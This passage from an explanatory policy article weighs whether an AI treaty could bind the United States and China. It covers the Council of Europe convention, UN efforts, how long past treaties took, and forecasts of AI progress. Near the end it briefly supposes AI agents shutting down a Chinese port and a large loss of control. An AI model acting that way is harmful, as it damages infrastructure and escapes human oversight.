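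Some of these countries have stronger leverage in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed the September Call. But the Dutch government already keeps ASML's best machines from China, largely at American request, so it has little left to withhold from Beijing. Withholding the machines from the factories that make Nvidia's chips would put pressure on Washington, but it would also hurt every European company that needs those chips.

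Market access therefore gives these countries enough leverage to spread testing and incident reporting for models on sale, but not enough to make the United States or China accept limits on training, which would need both governments' consent.

AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, thinks a treaty is the wrong goal for now. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years, while companies carried on undisturbed. He would rather see the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. That would not bind China, but it could change American companies' behavior much sooner than a treaty would.

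### A framework first, limits later

Governments began with a framework convention to protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required members to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol added limits 30 months later. This approach can bring in the United States and China early because the first step requires little of them. Both ratified the 1992 climate convention within eight months of its adoption, but neither was ever bound by a target under the Kyoto Protocol, which followed five years later.

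A framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it to countries outside Europe (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

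The exemptions make the convention a weak basis for a safety treaty. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That could exempt much of the work on models that companies use only internally. Each government may apply the convention's duties to private companies directly or choose other measures.

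The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. As of 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, and only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council member states. Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. China has not signed, and could join only after the convention is in force and every party agrees to invite it.

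The lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a treaty but so far works mainly as a signal, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Governments gain some reputation by signing and postpone the harder work of changing their laws. A light AI treaty between the United States and China could also stall after signing, before either country changes its laws.

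At the end of the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Gill has described it as a structure that countries can use to build their own safety systems, rather than a treaty or regulation, so it would not be a framework convention. It is meant to make national approaches compatible, with comparable tests and shared terms. The summit left military AI off its agenda.

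The Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the appeal, which is political and includes no funding commitment. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. The UN does have some institutions for this work. Governments held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where an independent scientific panel presented its preliminary report (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*).

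Governments can pursue more than one route at once. If European and UN experts agreed on how to test models and what an incident report should contain, American and Chinese negotiators could copy their work without accepting a global regulator. Limits on training are much more likely to start with a deal between the United States and China, because no third party can promise either country that the other will hold back.

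### How long earlier treaties took

The table shows when each treaty opened for signature and when each power ratified or acceded to it. The starting date is when one or more governments first formally proposed the treaty's central ban or limit.

| Treaty | First serious proposal | Signature | Entry into force | United States joined | China joined | Years from proposal to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
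| Partial Test Ban | 1954 | 1963 | 1963 | 1963 | Never | 9 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | 1970 | 1992 | 10 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1972 | 1975 | 1975 | 1984 | 4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1972 | 1993 | 1997 | 1997 | 1997 | 21 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1983 | 1987 | 1989 | 1988 | 1991 | 4 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1954 | 1996 | Not in force | Signed 1996, not ratified | Signed 1996, not ratified | 42 |
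| Paris Agreement | 2011 | 2016 | 2016 | 2016; left 2020, rejoined 2021, left 2026 | 2016 | 5 |

The starting point for both test bans is India's 1954 call for an end to nuclear testing. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it is an Irish resolution at the UN; for the Biological Weapons Convention, a British paper; for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a draft by the Soviet Union and its allies; for the Montreal Protocol, the Nordic proposal; and for the Paris Agreement, the decision in Durban to negotiate a climate deal covering all countries.

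Other start dates are defensible and would change the results a good deal. Counting from the start of formal negotiations in 1994 would reduce the Comprehensive Test Ban's time from 42 years to less than three. Counting from 1990, when the UN first ordered climate negotiations, would increase the Paris Agreement's time from five years to about 25.

The median time from proposal to signature is nine years. Binding both the United States and China took longer: five years for the Paris Agreement, eight for the Montreal Protocol, 16 for the Biological Weapons Convention, 25 for the Chemical Weapons Convention and 34 for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two nuclear test bans have never bound both. Part of this delay would not recur for AI, because it came from China's late entry into the treaty system. The People's Republic did not take China's UN seat until 1971 and joined few arms treaties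 before the 1980s.

None of the three treaties that bound both the United States and China within 20 years gave international inspectors a right to enter either country's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which included that right, took 25 years.

A list of concluded treaties makes success look more likely than it is, because it leaves out the negotiations that failed. It omits the Baruch Plan and the protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons in space, and in 1993 the UN General Assembly asked for one banning the production of nuclear material for bombs, but neither treaty exists.

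The closest precedent for an AI treaty is the attempt to regulate autonomous weapons, which governments first discussed in Geneva in 2014. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called for treaty negotiations to begin that November, according to the Future of Life Institute. Governments instead extended the existing talks until 2028.

### What a crisis can do

The Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba on 28 October 1962, and the Partial Test Ban followed just over nine months later. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after a paper reported the ozone hole in May 1985. They signed the convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl disaster.

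In all three cases, negotiators had already done much of the work. Test ban talks had been under way since 1958. Governments had signed the Vienna Convention two months before the ozone paper appeared, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl. The quickest agreements also required the least of governments. The accident convention sets no limits on nuclear activity, and the test ban needed no inspectors.

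The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 had no such result. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require power plants to do more to prevent long-term contamination. The United States opposed the amendment, and in February 2015, almost four years after the accident, governments settled for a political declaration. A frightening event was not enough to get the amendment adopted when it would have imposed costs on an existing industry. After an AI accident, a proposal to limit training might meet the same resistance.

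A crisis can also divide the countries that need to agree. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in China, American and Chinese officials blamed each other's country for the virus. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years later, and by then the United States had left the talks. If AI agents shut down a Chinese port and nobody could quickly show who had sent them, the two governments might blame each other, as they did in 2020, rather than reach an agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1963.

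The July incident fits this pattern so far. Within ten weeks of OpenAI's announcement, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for incidents, which restricts neither of them. A worse incident could briefly make leaders willing to accept more, but they would need a text to sign, which is a good reason to draft treaties before there is any prospect of concluding them. A crisis is not a reliable route to a treaty, though, because the first large loss of control might leave no time for negotiations.

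### Forecasts, and the pace of AI

There seems to be no sound public forecast of whether an AI treaty will bind the United States and China by the mid-2040s. Forecasters more often predict when AI will reach some level of ability. A useful forecast would specify what kind of treaty counts, so that readers don't mistake, say, a 60% chance of a notification treaty for a 60% chance of a ban on superintelligence. It would also state whether the treaty must be in force for both countries, how many forecasters answered, and when they did.

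Past treaties offer a rough starting point. Three of the seven in the table, or 43%, bound both powers within 20 years of the first proposal. Adding the Baruch Plan, the biological protocol, the space weapons ban and the ban on producing bomb material lowers the share to three in eleven, or 27%. But the table also omits successes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bound both powers within 17 years, and the 2013 Minamata Convention on mercury did so within about seven years of the decision to negotiate it. Including both raises the share to five in thirteen, or 38%.

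These percentages are not probabilities for an AI treaty. They depend heavily on which cases someone remembers to include, and most of the successes limited things the two powers valued much less than they value AI.

No government is known to have presented a draft treaty that would limit AI development, so the period the table measures has not begun. The Chemical Weapons Convention was signed nine years after the first proposal and entered into force four years later. At that pace, a government would have to propose a text by about 2032 for an AI treaty to be in force by 2045.

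AI could change a great deal in that time. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, if nothing disrupted scientific progress. The survey is now three years old, and the researchers might well give earlier dates today because AI has begun to speed up its own development. A treaty negotiated at the usual pace would arrive in time if such machines came in 2047, but not if they came around 2030.

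Slower progress would still cause trouble for the drafters. If training kept getting more efficient as fast as it did up to 2023, a run that now occupies 10,000 chips for a month would need only one chip after nine years, or about 50 chips on a low estimate of the pace. If negotiators started with a threshold suited to today's data centres, it might no longer cover the models that had worried them by the time the treaty was signed.
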